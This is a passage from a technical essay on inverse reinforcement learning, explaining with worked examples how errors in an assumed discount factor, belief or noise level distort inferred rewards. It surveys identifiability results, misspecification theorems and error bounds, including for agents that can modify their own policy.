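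A second discount factor can replace the second environment. Suppose two people have the same rewards as the agent with the cost, and the observer knows that one has γ = 0.9 and the other γ = 0.8. With β = 10, the first waits about 40% of the time and the second about 17%. Dividing the log odds of waiting by 10 gives the value of waiting minus the value of taking the smaller prize, which is −0.04 for the first person and −0.16 for the second. Lowering γ by 0.1 lowers the value of waiting by 0.12, so the state with the larger prize is worth 1.2. That state adds 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 to the first person's value of waiting, so the immediate reward for waiting must be 1.12 lower than the reward for taking the smaller prize. If the observer also knows that the smaller prize gives a reward of 1, the remaining 0.12 is the cost.

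The original condition is hard to check, so Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a calculation. They put the coefficients of the equations into a matrix and showed that the reward is identified up to a constant exactly when the matrix has rank 2n − 1, where n is the number of states. In 100 random problems with 18 states and five actions, the matrix always had the required rank of 35. If only the discount factor differs, giving every state the same value must be the only way to make all actions lead to equally good next states on average. The prize example fails this condition because the agent has a choice in only one state, so the calculation above also required the reward for the small prize and the fact that the end is worth 0.

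Some rewards remain hidden however many environments the observer sees. Rolland and colleagues proved that the reward is not identified if part of the state, such as the weather, changes on its own. An agent may love sunshine, but if it can't influence the weather, that preference adds the same amount to the value of every action. The observer may still be able to predict what the agent will do. In a simulated grid with wind, four agents facing different wind patterns provided enough data to train an optimal agent for other wind patterns. The hidden part of the reward would matter only if the agent gained some control over the wind.

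Assuming a particular form for the reward can also help. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, the rank was 552 instead of the required 799. But when Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, they could recover it exactly.

A deadline can provide the necessary variation within one environment, because an agent has less future to consider as the deadline approaches. Cao and colleagues proved that an observer who knows the final reward can then identify a reward that does not change over time, if the agent's actions can take it through sufficiently varied sequences of states. For example, if actions have deterministic effects and the agent can stay in its starting state and reach every other state within d steps, it is enough to observe how the agent acts with up to d + 1 steps left.

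An experimenter may also be able to choose the environments. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the experimenter selects a series of environments and sees an optimal policy in each. According to Cao and colleagues, suitable environments identify a reward that depends only on the state, up to a constant and scale. The scale stays unknown because a perfect optimiser makes the same choices when all its rewards double.

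Some environments reveal much more about an agent's reward than others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two grids with the same kinds of squares in different layouts. A reward learned in the first grid works in both, but a reward learned only in the second can fail in the first. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) developed a method that selects the environment expected to tell the observer most about the reward. In a test with 100 random mazes, a version of the method did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did with 100. It often selected mazes where the agent could not reach any goal. If the agent wanders at random there, the squares it can reach must be equally rewarding. The advantage disappeared when all the environments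 revealed the same information.

These results separate the reward from the discount factor and the beliefs only by assuming that the observer already knows both. Cao and colleagues assume that the observer knows the discount factor and the level of noise, and that the agent's beliefs are true. Villin and colleagues also assume that the level of noise is known, and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

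The equations provide a partial check on these assumptions. With ten states and two actions, fixing the reward up to a constant uses 19 of the 20 equations, leaving one that can conflict with the rest. A conflict would show that some assumption is false, but not which one. With five actions, 31 equations would be left over as checks. An observer can instead use a spare equation to estimate an unknown discount factor, as the exclusion restriction did in the two-town example.

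But impatience and a belief in a constant risk of everything ending produce the same behaviour in every environment if the end is always worth 0 and the agent can't affect the risk.

### Asking people what they believe

The observer could ask the agents how likely the prize is to arrive. The doubtful agent would say 8/9, and the other two would say that it is certain. The economist Charles Manski argued in *Measuring Expectations* (2004) that economists should ask people for probabilities instead of assuming rational expectations.

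For this purpose, an answer is accurate if it matches the belief the person uses to plan, whether or not that belief is true. Even a small mismatch can matter. In the prize example, waiting becomes the better choice once the probability of the prize exceeds 1/1.08, or about 93%. If the doubtful agent plans with 89% but says 95%, an observer who trusts the answer will calculate that the agent should wait. When the agent takes the 1 instead, the observer will look for a second error that does not exist.

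People may also give answers that justify what they have already chosen. This was the objection to the study in which participants estimated their chance of receiving delayed rewards just after choosing between them. Paying for accurate forecasts does not always help, as Tsakas's example of the wife showed. Some beliefs are also hard to put into words. The Lunar Lander players might not have been able to say that they expected a slower game.

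Stated beliefs are more convincing if they also predict choices. Suppose an agent takes an immediate reward of 1 and says the later reward has an 89% chance of arriving. After receiving a guarantee, it says 100% and starts to wait. A false belief explains both changes, whereas a penalty for declining the immediate reward explains neither unless the guarantee also removed the penalty. If the agent says 100% from the start and still takes the immediate reward, that is evidence against a false belief, but it doesn't show whether impatience or a penalty is responsible.

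### Inferring everything together

Evans and colleagues built a model that infers rewards, beliefs, discounting and noise together. It starts with a prior probability for each combination, then uses Bayes' rule to increase the probability of combinations that make the observed actions likely.

This method cannot separate explanations that always predict the same behaviour. Suppose an observer of the original prize choice assigns prior probabilities of 50% to impatience, 30% to doubt and 20% to a cost. The three agents choose each action with the same probability, so even a million observations would leave the observer's probabilities unchanged. To update them, the observer needs to see a situation where the agents would act differently.

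Evans and colleagues compared the model's inferences with people's in three experiments about an imaginary person looking for lunch. In one scenario, the person sets off on the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe but ends up in a doughnut shop on the way. The same shop has a closer branch, so someone who wanted doughnuts from the start should have gone there. The other scenario is the long walk to the cafe described in the first section.

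The first experiment had 120 participants. They knew that the person had accurate information about the restaurants, and they had seen the person choose the cafe twice before. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the person gave in to temptation in the first scenario and avoided it in the second.

In the second experiment, 71 participants wrote their own explanations without this background. They often suggested false beliefs, such as not knowing that the closer doughnut shop was open, or a preference for one shop over the other. In each scenario, the model's top three explanations were the same as the participants'. The model gave less weight to temptation than to false beliefs or preferences, because temptation fits only if the cafe is better than the doughnuts by just the right amount.

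In the third experiment, 50 participants saw the person choose the doughnut shop twice and the cafe once. The model assigned a 59% probability to the person preferring the cafe, because the one trip to the cafe took the longer route that avoids temptation. Under a model without time inconsistency, the same choices implied a preference for doughnuts. Of the participants, 54% thought the person preferred the cafe (margin of error: seven percentage points), which is weak evidence that most people make the same inference as the first model.

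These experiments show that the model's explanations of behaviour roughly match people's. They can't show that the explanations are correct, because the person was imaginary and had no real preferences to recover. The model's inferences also depend on the prior. When Evans and colleagues lowered the prior probability of noisy choices, the probability of a preference for the cafe rose above 59%.

Another option is to use data to learn how people plan, instead of specifying their possible biases by hand. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planning method and the reward in separate steps, but Skalse and Abate report that the attempt ran into serious practical difficulties.

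### Is the simplest explanation the right one?

When several explanations fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue that this rule does not recover a person's reward function. They split behaviour into a reward and a planner that turns rewards into a policy. False beliefs, impatience and all other biases belong to the planner.

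With no limits on the planner, every reward function fits every policy, because the planner's output need not depend on the reward. More observations do not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, which would include both tests on the prize example.

They then measure the complexity of each split by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Three splits are very simple once we have a program for the policy. The table shows these three for an agent that takes the 1 in the prize example, along with a fourth split that reverses a sensible one.

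| Split | Reward | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Follows the policy whatever the reward |
| Greedy | 1 for taking the prize, 0 for waiting | Picks the highest immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy | −1 for taking the prize, 0 for waiting | Picks the lowest immediate reward |
| Reversed | −1 for the small prize, −1.2 for the large one | Picks the lowest discounted value, with γ = 0.8 |

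The first three are among the simplest splits. Any split that fits lets us compute the policy by applying the planner to the reward, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Each of the three adds only a few instructions to the policy's program, so they are all within a small constant of the simplest split, provided that the programming language can express these instructions briefly. The reversed split needs only two extra minus signs, so it is about as simple as the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann show similar results for measures of complexity that include running time.

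Choosing the wrong split could seriously mislead anyone who wants to help the agent. Under the indifferent split, nothing matters to the agent. Under the greedy split, it never makes mistakes, and under the reversed split, it wants to avoid prizes.

Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that Occam's razor picks the wrong split also requires the sensible split to be clearly more complex than these, which they conjecture. Their main argument is that a sensible split has to specify how biased a person is in every situation, which the policy alone does not. For example, it must count paying more for chocolate after seeing an irrelevant number as a bias, but not paying more for better chocolate. They add that people disagree about which choices are irrational, and that nobody has found a simple way to derive a sensible split from behaviour.

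The main reply is that the sensible split may be the shortest way to produce the policy. If people act because they want things and plan imperfectly, a program that describes their wants and their planning could be shorter than one that describes their behaviour directly. The sensible split could then be very complex and still be the simplest that fits. If this reply failed, a similar argument against Occam's razor would apply to physics, where we can replace the laws of nature with a single law that the observed history must happen, yet few scientists would give up the razor for that reason.

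This reply is right that the theorem leaves the question open. Under a standard simplicity prior, each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's probability, so the sensible split would be about a million times as probable as a rival 20 bits longer. Twenty bits is tiny next to any program that describes human behaviour, so the theorem allows for such a difference, but nobody has shown that it exists. The reply is weakest against the reversed split, since the choice of programming language could decide which of two nearly equal programs is shorter. The comparison with physics is also incomplete, because someone who wants to help a person has to know which part of the explanation is the reward, while a physicist can use either of two theories that make all the same predictions.

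### What extra assumptions could do

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about rewards or planners that behaviour alone can't establish. Even the weak assumption that agents do better than chance at getting what they want rules out the indifferent, anti-greedy and reversed splits in the table.

The greedy split remains a possible explanation, since its agent always gets the most reward available. We could rule it out by assuming that rewards come only from prizes. A greedy planner would then never wait, because waiting brings no immediate prize, so it could not explain an agent that waits in either test. But this assumption would also rule out the agent that feels a penalty of 0.12 when it declines a prize, and that agent's error is one of the three we are trying to tell apart.

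People usually agree about what others want, as many participants did in the experiments by Evans and colleagues. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share normative assumptions. But they also cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

Looking inside the agent might reduce the need for such assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but Bob bets confidently, and she calls. She may want the money and think, judging by the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, judging by his confidence, that she will probably lose. Her call fits both explanations, which have opposite rewards and opposite beliefs. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether it estimates her chances from the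 cards or from Bob's behaviour, if we knew what its variables stood for. With a human Alice, we could watch what she does when she knows Bob's hand. This is the same idea as guaranteeing the prize, and it works only if learning his hand doesn't change what she wants.

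## What goes wrong when a reward is inferred under the wrong discount factor or belief?

An observer who cannot run further tests may assume a discount factor and a belief. If the observer assumes γ = 0.9 for the impatient agent in the prize example, the inferred reward will include a penalty of 0.12 for waiting that is not in the agent's true reward, but it will still correctly predict all the agent's choices between these two prizes.

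An error in the inferred reward matters once someone uses that reward for another purpose. Suppose an assistant chooses on the agent's behalf, using the inferred reward and the correct discount factor of 0.9. It takes the prize of 1, although waiting is worth 1.08 by the agent's real reward, so it repeats the agent's mistake and loses 0.08.

Skalse and Abate make a similar distinction between two uses of IRL. Finding out what a person wants requires their true reward, while training a robot to imitate an expert only requires a reward that helps the robot imitate. Skalse and Abate also prove that it is harmless for several rewards to fit the agent's policy if the agent really is a softmax agent and the observer knows its discount factor and belief. Every such reward then ranks all policies correctly at that discount factor and under those transition probabilities. This guarantee is lost if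 the reward is inferred under the wrong discount factor or belief, or used under a different discount factor or different transition probabilities.

### A change that cancels at only one discount factor

Skalse and Abate use a chain of three states to illustrate the problem. An agent in the first state can go straight to the last or pass through the middle one. Suppose the step from the middle state to the last has a reward of 5 and the other steps have 0. At γ = 0.95, the route through the middle is worth 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 and the direct route is worth 0.

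We now add 0.95X to the reward for entering the middle state and subtract X from the reward for leaving it. This is potential shaping at γ = 0.95, with a potential of X in the middle state. If X = 1,000, the two rewards become 950 and −995. The table shows the value of the route through the middle state.

| Rewards for entering and leaving the middle state | Value at γ = 0.95 | Value at γ = 0.96 |
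|---|---|---|
| 0 and 5 | 4.75 | 4.8 |
| 950 and −995 | 4.75 | −5.2 |

An agent with γ = 0.95 behaves the same way with either pair of rewards, so its behaviour can't show which pair it has. At γ = 0.96, the route through the middle is better under the first pair and the direct route is better under the second.

In general, if the change cancels at γ₁, it alters the value of the route at γ₂ by γ₁X − γ₂X = (γ₁ − γ₂)X. Here that is −0.01 × 1,000 = −10. A smaller gap between the discount factors does not limit the error, because X can be any size. With a gap of 0.0001, an X of 100,000 has the same effect. A negative X makes the route look better than it is. In a similar way, the altered gym rewards left a hyperbolic agent's behaviour unchanged but misled an exponential planner.

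### A change that cancels under only one belief

For transition probabilities, Skalse and Abate use a grid where an agent that leaves on one side comes back on the other. In the slippery version, an agent that tries to go right moves right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability 1/3. The other three actions slip in the same way. In the second version, every action works as intended.

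The following two reward functions depend on the move the agent actually makes.

| Actual move | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Up or down | 0 | 0 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Left | −1 | 1 |

On the slippery grid, trying to go right earns an average of 1 under the first reward and (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 under the second. Trying to go left earns −1 under both, and going up or down earns 0. The two rewards differ only by next-state redistribution, so they produce the same behaviour. When the slipping stops, the agent goes right under the first reward and left under the second.

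The same problem can arise even if the agent slips only 1% of the time. If we change the second reward for diagonal moves from 2 and −2 to 199 and −199, trying to go right still earns 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × 199 = 1. Someone who observed the agent on this grid and then used this reward on a grid without slipping could send the agent in exactly the wrong direction.

### How different can the rewards be?

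Skalse and Abate measure the difference between two rewards after removing everything that doesn't affect how the rewards rank policies. They replace each reward with the smallest one (by its sum of squares) that potential shaping and next-state redistribution can produce from it. They then rescale both results to length 1, so that doubling a reward doesn't change the distance. The distance is half the length of the straight line between the rescaled rewards.

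This distance ranges from 0, when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. If neither reward gives every policy the same value, the distance is the sine of half the angle between the two rewards, so an angle of 60 degrees gives 0.5 and a right angle gives about 0.71. Skalse and Abate describe 0.5 as very large.

The distance also limits how much harm the wrong reward can do. Suppose someone switches from one policy to another that the inferred reward ranks at least as high. The loss under the true reward, as a share of the gap between its best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the distance. Skalse and Abate also prove a converse, that if the distance is large, some such switch would cause a large loss. Both results hold for the discount factor and transition probabilities used to calculate the distance.

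With this measure, they prove the results in the table, for optimal agents and for both kinds of softmax agent.

| What differs | The observer's model is right, but someone uses the reward under a different value | The observer infers the reward under the wrong value |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor | The rewards that fit can be at a distance of 1 from each other (Theorems 54 and 55) | No guarantee of an error below 0.5 (Theorems 63 and 74) |
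| Transition probabilities | The rewards that fit can be at a distance of 1 from each other (Theorems 52 and 53) | No guarantee of an error below 0.5 (Theorems 62 and 73) |

In all four cases, the inferred reward may not even have the same optimal policies as the true one. The results in the middle column hold for any policy the observer sees. The discount results require only that, in at least one state, the agent's actions affect where it goes next. Otherwise the discount factor would never affect its choices.

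These theorems apply however small the error in γ or in the transition probabilities is. Estimates of how quickly people discount the future vary widely, so an observer is unlikely to get γ exactly right, as Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, an earlier version of part of this work.

The results in the last column hold whichever discount factor we use to judge the inferred reward. To see why, suppose the agent in the chain has γ = 0.95 and the observer assumes 0.96. If we judge the reward at 0.95, the observer may have chosen any of several rewards that agree at 0.96 but disagree at 0.95. If we judge it at 0.96, the problem is that the observer can't distinguish some true rewards. An agent with rewards of 0 and 5 behaves identically to one with rewards of 950 and −995, so the observer infers the same thing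 about both. But at 0.96 the two agents should take different routes, so the observer must be wrong about one of them. The figure of 0.5 comes from the same reasoning, because if two rewards are a distance of 1 apart, a third can't be closer than 0.5 to both.

Assuming the wrong noise parameter β for a softmax agent is less serious, because the inferred reward is then too large or too small by a constant factor, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Skalse and Abate prove that this is the only kind of error in the softmax model that always preserves the ranking.

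### How much does the worst case matter?

These theorems rule out a guarantee, which takes only one bad pair of rewards, so they do not show that a typical inferred reward is far from the truth. In the chain, an observer who assumes γ = 0.96 can explain the agent with γ = 0.95 by rewards of −0.05 and 5, since −0.05 + 0.96 × 5 = 4.75. These rewards are almost the true ones. Rewards in the hundreds fit equally well, but a method that favours small rewards would not select them.

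Learning from any finite sample would also fail this standard. Skalse and Abate prove that no model in which the policy changes continuously with the reward, including both softmax models, is robust to arbitrarily small errors in the observed policy. If we scale a reward and its negative down towards 0, the agents with these rewards both act almost at random, so their policies become nearly identical. Requiring rewards to have a certain size doesn't solve this, because we can add the same large potential shaping to both. People do sometimes learn useful rewards from limited data, so a model can fail this standard and still work well in ordinary cases.

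Restricting the rewards the observer considers can rule out the worst pairs. Suppose every reward in the chain lies between −10 and 10. The reward for leaving the middle state is 5 − X, so X is at most 15, and a gap of 0.01 between the discount factors changes the value of the route by at most 0.15. That is far too little to reverse a preference worth 4.8, but it could still reverse one worth 0.1, so the limit helps only when the agent's options differ enough in value.

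Skalse and Abate suggest a stricter limit, in which only one transition has a nonzero reward. Three such rewards fit the agent in the chain: 5 for leaving the middle state, 4.75 for entering it, or −4.75 for taking the direct route. At γ = 0.96 the route through the middle is better under all three, by 4.8, 4.75 and 4.75 respectively.

For transition probabilities, one restriction is to consider only rewards that depend on the state and action, which rules out next-state redistribution. Under this restriction, the observer on the slippery grid would infer a reward of 1 for choosing right and −1 for choosing left, and would expect the agent to keep going right when the slipping stops. This is correct if the agent cares about the action itself. If the agent has the second reward in the table, the restriction does not hold, and advice to keep going right would be the opposite of what the agent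 wants.

A restriction therefore helps only if the true reward satisfies it. Even then, it may not protect an observer who has the wrong transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate show that a softmax observer still ranks every policy correctly only if, for every reward the restriction allows, the mistake has the same effect as changing the noise level. They add that if the true reward is probably simple, and the learning method looks for simple rewards, it is enough for the model to be robust on the set of simple rewards. They do not work out how often this would be the case.

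### When imitation tolerates a wrong belief

Viano and colleagues reached a more encouraging result for imitation. Their learner sees how often the expert visits each state, but does not know about the mismatch between their environments. It looks for a reward and a softmax policy that would produce the same visits in its own environment. If the true reward depends only on the state, the learner's loss compared with having had an expert from its own environment is at most

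γ × R_max × d / (1 − γ)²,

where R_max is the size of the largest reward. The mismatch d is the largest difference between the two environments' transition probabilities for any state and action, added up over the possible next states. As d shrinks to 0, so does this bound.

In one example, the agent chooses once between a safe action and a bad one. In the learner's environment, the safe action always leads to a good state, with a reward of 1 at every step, and the bad action leads to a bad state, with a reward of −1 at every step. In the expert's environment, the safe action instead leads to the bad state with probability ε, so the expert sometimes ends up there even though it always chooses the safe action. To match how often the expert is in the bad state, the learner chooses the bad action with probability ε.

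With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, the mismatch is d = 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1. The learner would earn 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9 by always choosing the safe action, but its actual policy earns 8.1, a loss of 0.9, or 10%. The general bound on the loss is 9 for these values, so the actual loss can be much smaller than the bound.

This does not contradict Skalse and Abate's theorems. Viano and colleagues measure the loss from one policy, in the same environment the learner used to infer the reward. The distance between rewards depends on how they rank every policy, relative to how much the policies differ in value. The learner in the example would still wrongly conclude that the expert sometimes wants to reach the bad state.

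To reduce the loss, Viano and colleagues train the learner with an imaginary opponent that takes control on a fixed share of steps and makes the worst possible move. In the example, an opponent that controls 5% of steps accounts for all the expert's visits to the bad state, so the learner always chooses the safe action and the loss falls to zero.

The tests of this method used four grid worlds and a fifth environment with coloured objects. At each step, the expert jumped to a random state with a probability between 0 and 0.2, and the learner did so with a probability between 0 and 0.1. The standard method performed worse as the gap between these probabilities grew, while the new method's performance stayed closer to that of a learner that knew the true reward. When the gap was small, the new method sometimes did slightly worse than the standard one because its precautions were unnecessary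 there. It also requires a reasonable guess at the size of the mismatch. If the opponent is too weak, performance still declines as the mismatch grows.

### Can inference be worse than no inference?

Errors in an inferred reward are hard to measure in experiments with people, because nobody knows the true reward. Chan and colleagues therefore simulated biased agents with known rewards. They created 20 random environments, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. They then used Bayes' rule to infer the reward from sequences of 3, 15 or 30 steps, and scored each inference by its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the true reward, so lower scores are better.

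When the observer knew the agent's bias, the bias often helped the observer infer the reward. With the right strength of bias and enough data, every bias tested except a distorted perception of gains and losses could make the reward easier to infer than perfectly rational behaviour did. For example, suppose the later reward in the prize example is either 1.2 or 1.5, and only the agent knows which. A perfect planner with γ = 0.9 waits in both cases, so its choice doesn't reveal the size of the prize. A planner with γ = 0.8 waits only for the 1.5, so an observer who knows its discount factor can work out the size from its choice.

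When the observer treated a biased agent as noisy but rational, the inference could be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. An observer who assumed the right type of bias, but only roughly the right strength, did better than one who assumed the agent was noisy but rational.

In the prize example, the impatient agent has γ = 0.8, β = 10 and no penalty for waiting. An observer initially considers no penalty and a penalty of 0.12 equally likely, then sees the agent take the immediate prize in 30 of 50 choices, its usual rate.

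| Observer's assumptions | Probability given to the true reward | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| No inference | 50% | 0.69 |
| γ = 0.9, β = 10 | 0.01% | 8.90 |
| γ = 0.9, β = 1 | 35% | 1.06 |
| γ = 0.85, β = 10 | 44% | 0.82 |
| γ = 0.82, β = 10 | 99% | 0.01 |

If the observer assumes γ = 0.9 and the correct noise level, it becomes almost certain of the wrong reward, and more data would make it more certain. If it assumes γ = 0.82, which is still not the exact value, it identifies the true reward. The observer here has only two rewards to choose from, so a small error in γ does little harm, but a large one leads it to the wrong reward.

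The third row illustrates a finding from *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) that overestimating β did much more harm than underestimating it. The paper studies a robot that infers a reward from demonstrations, comparisons between two paths, or a person's decision about when to stop it. When a person makes a suboptimal choice, the probability of that choice under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises, so the robot treats the mistake as strong evidence for some other reward. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's result that a wrong β is harmless, because their result assumes that the observer knows the exact policy and can rescale the reward freely, whereas Ghosal and colleagues gave the robot only five responses and a fixed list of 1,000 rewards.

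They recommend estimating β first, by asking people to pursue rewards that the researchers already know. In simulated grid worlds, they estimated it from five responses to each of four known rewards. When the simulated person was very noisy, the robot inferred the reward much better with this estimate than with the common default of β = 1, and almost as well as with the true value. The estimate also helped when the person had a systematic bias, such as short-sightedness, that the robot's model left out.

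In the prize example, an observer who assumes γ = 0.9 and knows the true reward will see the agent choose what looks like the worse option 60% of the time. The best estimate of β is then 0, so the agent seems to choose at random, and the observer will learn nothing from its later choices and stay at 50%. That is far better than 0.01%, but an observer who allowed for impatience and assumed γ = 0.82 would reach 99%.

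## How large is each error, and can one offset another?

In the prize example, the three errors are about the same size. The impatient agent's discount factor is too low by 0.1, the doubtful agent's probability is too low by about 0.11, and the third agent's reward for waiting is too low by 0.12. The sizes are this close only because the later prize is worth about 1 and nothing follows it. In a longer task, a small error in the discount factor or the belief can produce the same behaviour as a very large error in the reward.

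### Converting one size into another

If every reward lies between 0 and 1, an agent can collect at most 1/(1 − γ) in total discounted reward, which is 20 when γ = 0.95.

The discount-to-reward formula changes the reward for each action by (γ₁ − γ₂)E[V(s′)]. Since V lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ₁), the size of this change is at most |γ₁ − γ₂|/(1 − γ₁). To describe an agent with γ = 0.95 as one with γ = 0.99, we may have to lower some rewards by as much as 0.04 × 20 = 0.8, when rewards range only from 0 to 1.

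These changes all have the same sign, so we can reduce their maximum size by adding a constant to every reward. In a task that never ends, this does not affect any choice. For example, if the changes lie between −0.8 and 0, adding 0.4 to all of them puts them between −0.4 and 0.4.

In some tasks, the change to the rewards cannot be made any smaller. Suppose an agent chooses once between a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever and a state that gives 0 forever. The two action values differ by 0.95 × 20 = 19 at γ = 0.95, and by 0.99 × 100 = 99 at γ = 0.99. For a softmax agent with γ = 0.99 to choose with the same probabilities as one with γ = 0.95, the difference has to shrink by 80. If no reward changes by more than x, the difference can shrink by at most 2x × 100, so x must be at least 0.4. A perfect optimiser picks the state with reward 1 at either discount factor, so the rewards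 need not change if we compare only the best actions.

For beliefs, the change of reward is γ(E₁[V(s′)] − E₂[V(s′)]). If the two beliefs never differ by more than ε in the probability of any event, the expected values differ most when the beliefs disagree about whether a probability of ε goes to the best state or the worst. The change is then at most γε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.95 × 0.01 × 20 = 0.19, so an error of 0.01 in belief can look like an error of 0.19 in reward. Adding a constant helps less than it does for discounting, because the agent may be too optimistic about some actions and too pessimistic about others. If it is too pessimistic about all of them, the changes lie between −0.19 and 0, and a constant of 0.095 halves the largest possible change.

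Both limits depend on how much the states differ in value. If every state were worth between 19 and 20, the discount changes would shrink to 0.02 after adding a constant, and the belief changes to 0.0095.

We can also describe the same impatience as a belief that the agent has a 1 − 0.95/0.99, or about 4%, chance of not surviving each step. So we can describe the same agent by an error of 0.04 in its discount factor, 0.04 in its belief, or as much as 0.4 in its reward.

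### How much each error can cost

An error can be large and harmless, so we also need to know how much value the agent loses because of it. Tětek and colleagues handle both reward and belief errors with one lemma (Lemma 8). Suppose an agent's estimate of every policy's value, in every situation, is within ε of the true value. The agent may undervalue the best policy by ε and overvalue another by ε, so the policy it chooses is at most 2ε worse than the best.

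| Error | Largest possible loss | At γ = 0.95 with an error of 0.01 (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.4 |
| Belief | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 6.4 |
| Discount factor (γ instead of γ*) | about (2γ*ᵏ − 1)/(1 − γ*), where γᵏ = 1/2 | 2.5 (0.94 instead of 0.95) |

The reward bound follows because an error of ε at every step changes the value of a policy by at most ε/(1 − γ). An agent's loss can equal the reward bound. Suppose two actions give rewards of 1 and 0.98 at every step, but the agent thinks both give 0.99. It may always choose the worse one, losing 0.02 a step and 0.4 in total after discounting.

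A false belief of the same size can reduce reward by 16 times as much because its effects accumulate. If the belief about each step is wrong by at most ε, the forecast for t steps ahead can be wrong by 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ. With ε = 0.01, that is 1% for the next step but 18% for 20 steps ahead. Discounting these errors and adding them up gives 3.2, which the lemma doubles to 6.4. The loss comes close to this if one action keeps a reward of 1 coming for certain, while another carries a 2% risk at each step of losing it for good. An agent that thinks both carry a 1% risk is indifferent between them and may always take the risky action. That action is worth 1/(1 − 0.95 × 0.98), or about 14.5, while the certain one is worth 20, so the agent loses 5.5.

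*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) proves that 3.2 is the tightest possible limit on the error in a single policy's value. An older result, the simulation lemma, gives 3.8, which we can get by converting the belief error into a reward error of 0.19 and multiplying by 20. This older limit is too high because it counts a new mistake at every step, even when the forecast has already gone wrong. With γ = 0.99 and a belief error of 0.02, the lemma gives 198, although no policy can be worth more than 100, while the exact limit is about 66. In Lobel and Parr's worst case, the belief error has the same effect as lowering the discount factor from γ to γ(1 − ε), which is equivalent to believing there is a constant risk that everything will end.

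The simulation lemma is still a good guide when errors are very small. As *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes, the loss from a belief error then grows with the square of the horizon, 1/(1 − γ). The loss from a reward error grows only in proportion to the horizon.

Tětek and colleagues looked for the pair of plans that would most mislead an impatient agent. One plan pays 1 at each of the first k steps and nothing afterwards. The other pays nothing for k steps and then 1 at every step forever. An agent with discount factor γ is indifferent between them when γᵏ = 1/2. For γ = 0.95, that value of k lies between 13 and 14, so the agent prefers 14 steps of reward now to an endless reward that starts afterwards. If the correct discount factor is 0.99, the plan it chooses is worth 13.1 and the other 86.9. The loss of 73.7 is just below the bound of 74.6.

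The approximation printed in their paper omits a minus sign from the exponent k, which should be −1/lg γ rather than 1/lg γ, where lg is the logarithm to base 2. For an agent with exactly the right discount factor, the printed exponent gives a loss of 3/(1 − γ*), three times the maximum possible loss, instead of zero. Their exact theorem uses the correct sign.

All these figures are worst cases. Tětek and colleagues also constructed environments where the errors are random, each equally likely to be +ε or −ε. At γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.01, the average loss is about 0.1 for errors in reward and 0.46 for errors in belief. Both losses are much smaller than in the worst case, but errors in belief still cause the larger one.

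### Agents that modify themselves

Tětek and colleagues derived these bounds to find out what happens when an agent can change its own policy. In their model, taken from Everitt and colleagues (2016), the agent chooses at each step both an action and the policy it will use at the next step. Everitt and colleagues had shown that this freedom does not harm a perfect optimiser with correct knowledge.

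Self-modification does not make things worse for a perfect optimiser with a wrong reward, belief or discount factor. It judges every possible modification by its own knowledge, and by that standard it already has the best policy. Its loss stays within the same bounds however long it runs.

An agent that has the right knowledge but optimises imperfectly can get worse over time. Suppose it accepts any plan whose value at the start is within ε of the best. A loss of L that begins at step t reduces the value at the start by only γᵗ⁻¹L, so the agent may accept any L up to ε/γᵗ⁻¹. This limit grows exponentially with t until it reaches 1/(1 − γ), the largest possible loss.

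With γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.1, the possible loss is 0.1 at the first step, 1.2 at step 50 and 16 at step 100. The proof constructs an agent that nearly reaches the limit. For these values, it earns 1 at each of the first 104 steps and nothing afterwards. The resulting loss is less than 0.1 when measured from the start, but the full 20 when measured from step 105. Heavier discounting makes the possible loss grow faster. With γ = 0.5, it reaches its maximum by the sixth step.

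Whether this matters depends on why the agent discounts. If later rewards really are worth less, the agent has lost at most 0.1. But designers often use a discount factor only to make planning easier, and then the later loss counts in full.

The contrast with agents that cannot modify themselves also depends partly on Tětek and colleagues' assumption that such an agent stays within ε of the best at every step. The self-modifying agent has to meet this standard only at the start. An ordinary policy that counts steps could also work for 104 steps and then stop. So the decline comes from judging the whole future only once, with some tolerance, and self-modification is one way for that to happen.

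### Why redescribing the agent does not remove the danger

These results seem to conflict with the earlier result that perfect optimisers with reward errors do not get worse over time. Every policy is optimal for some reward, so we can redescribe the agent that stops working after 104 steps as a perfect optimiser with a reward error.

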